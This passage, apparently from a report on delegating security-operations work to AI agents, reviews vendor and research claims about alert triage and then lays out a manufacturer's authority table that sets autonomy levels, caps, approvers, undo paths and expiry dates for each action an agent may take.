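No organization appears to have published its error rates as it moved software through stages like these. PayPal's security chief gave no figures for the cases his company now handles without people. *CISO at F500 Company on automating security operations with AI agents* is Asplund's interview with the security chief of an unnamed Fortune 500 company, who uses agents to triage alerts and keeps people in charge of critical decisions. The account is a useful example of where a large company starts, but nobody can check it.

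More measurements are available for research systems. *CORTEX* describes AACT, which learns from analysts' past actions to close harmless alerts and escalate critical ones. AACT's developers report that it reduced analysts' work and missed few attacks. But such a system can also learn analysts' mistakes, and closing alerts requires much less authority than isolating machines.

Most of the advice on stages comes from companies, including Elastic and Snyk, that sell the software and benefit when customers reach the last stage. Erez Yalon of Checkmarx, another vendor, was more cautious, telling IT Brew that an organization whose security isn't mature enough to take on more staff isn't mature enough to let AI control it.

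### The manufacturer's authority table

The completed table assumes that the agent has passed both trial quarters and that the accountable people sign on Tuesday, June 1, 2027. It uses Zeltser's levels, which run from L0 (a person does the work) through L2 (a person approves first) to L4 (a person only audits later). If the lead hasn't answered a request within ten minutes, her backup takes it over.

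| Action | System class | Level | Cap | Approver | Undo path | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a program that reads stored passwords | Office workstations | L4, as a preset rule | None | SOC manager, for the rule and any change to it | Help desk restarts the program | June 6, 2028, but the rule stays on if the review is late |
| Quarantine an exact copy of known malware | Office workstations | L4 | Five machines per order | Lead, above five | Help desk restores the file from quarantine | December 7, 2027 |
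| Isolate the machine that raised a high-confidence alert | Office workstations | L3 from 6 p.m. to 8 a.m., L2 by day | Five until the lead resets the count, 50 in attack mode | Lead, by day and above the cap | Help desk releases it once the lead marks the alert false | September 7, 2027 |
| Disable the account in use on an isolated machine | Ordinary users | Same as isolation | Same as isolation | Lead, by day and above the cap | Help desk enables it after checking who is calling | September 7, 2027 |
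| Lock an account that shows signs of takeover | Finance chief | L3, with a phone call to the lead | One account | Nobody beforehand | Lead unlocks it after speaking to the finance chief | September 7, 2027 |
| Disable or delete a firewall rule | Office firewalls | L3 to disable, L2 to delete | One rule a night | Network engineer, for deletions | Engineer enables the rule or restores a saved copy | December 7, 2027 |
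| End remote sessions | Factory | L3 if nobody registered the session, L2 otherwise | None for unregistered sessions | Shift supervisor, for registered sessions | Supervisor lets the engineer reconnect | December 7, 2027 |
| Isolate a server | All servers except the scheduler | L1, because the agent's login can't do it | One server per decision | Lead, or the owner if the server is on the protected list | Lead releases it from the console | December 7, 2027 |
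| Cut the connection to the office network | Production scheduler | L2, or L3 after 20 minutes without an answer, through a playbook with its own login | This one block | Lead, under a rule the factory manager has signed | Lead removes the block | September 7, 2027 |
| Isolate completely | Production scheduler | L1, because the agent's login can't do it | One machine | Factory manager or deputy | Lead releases it while the factory works from printed schedules | December 7, 2027 |
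| Isolate or change | Operator screens, controllers and safety systems | L0 | Zero | Shift supervisor, or the responsible engineers for safety systems | Staff run the machine by hand until engineers reconnect it | No grant to expire |
| Delete logs | All systems | L0 | Zero | Nobody | None | No grant to expire |
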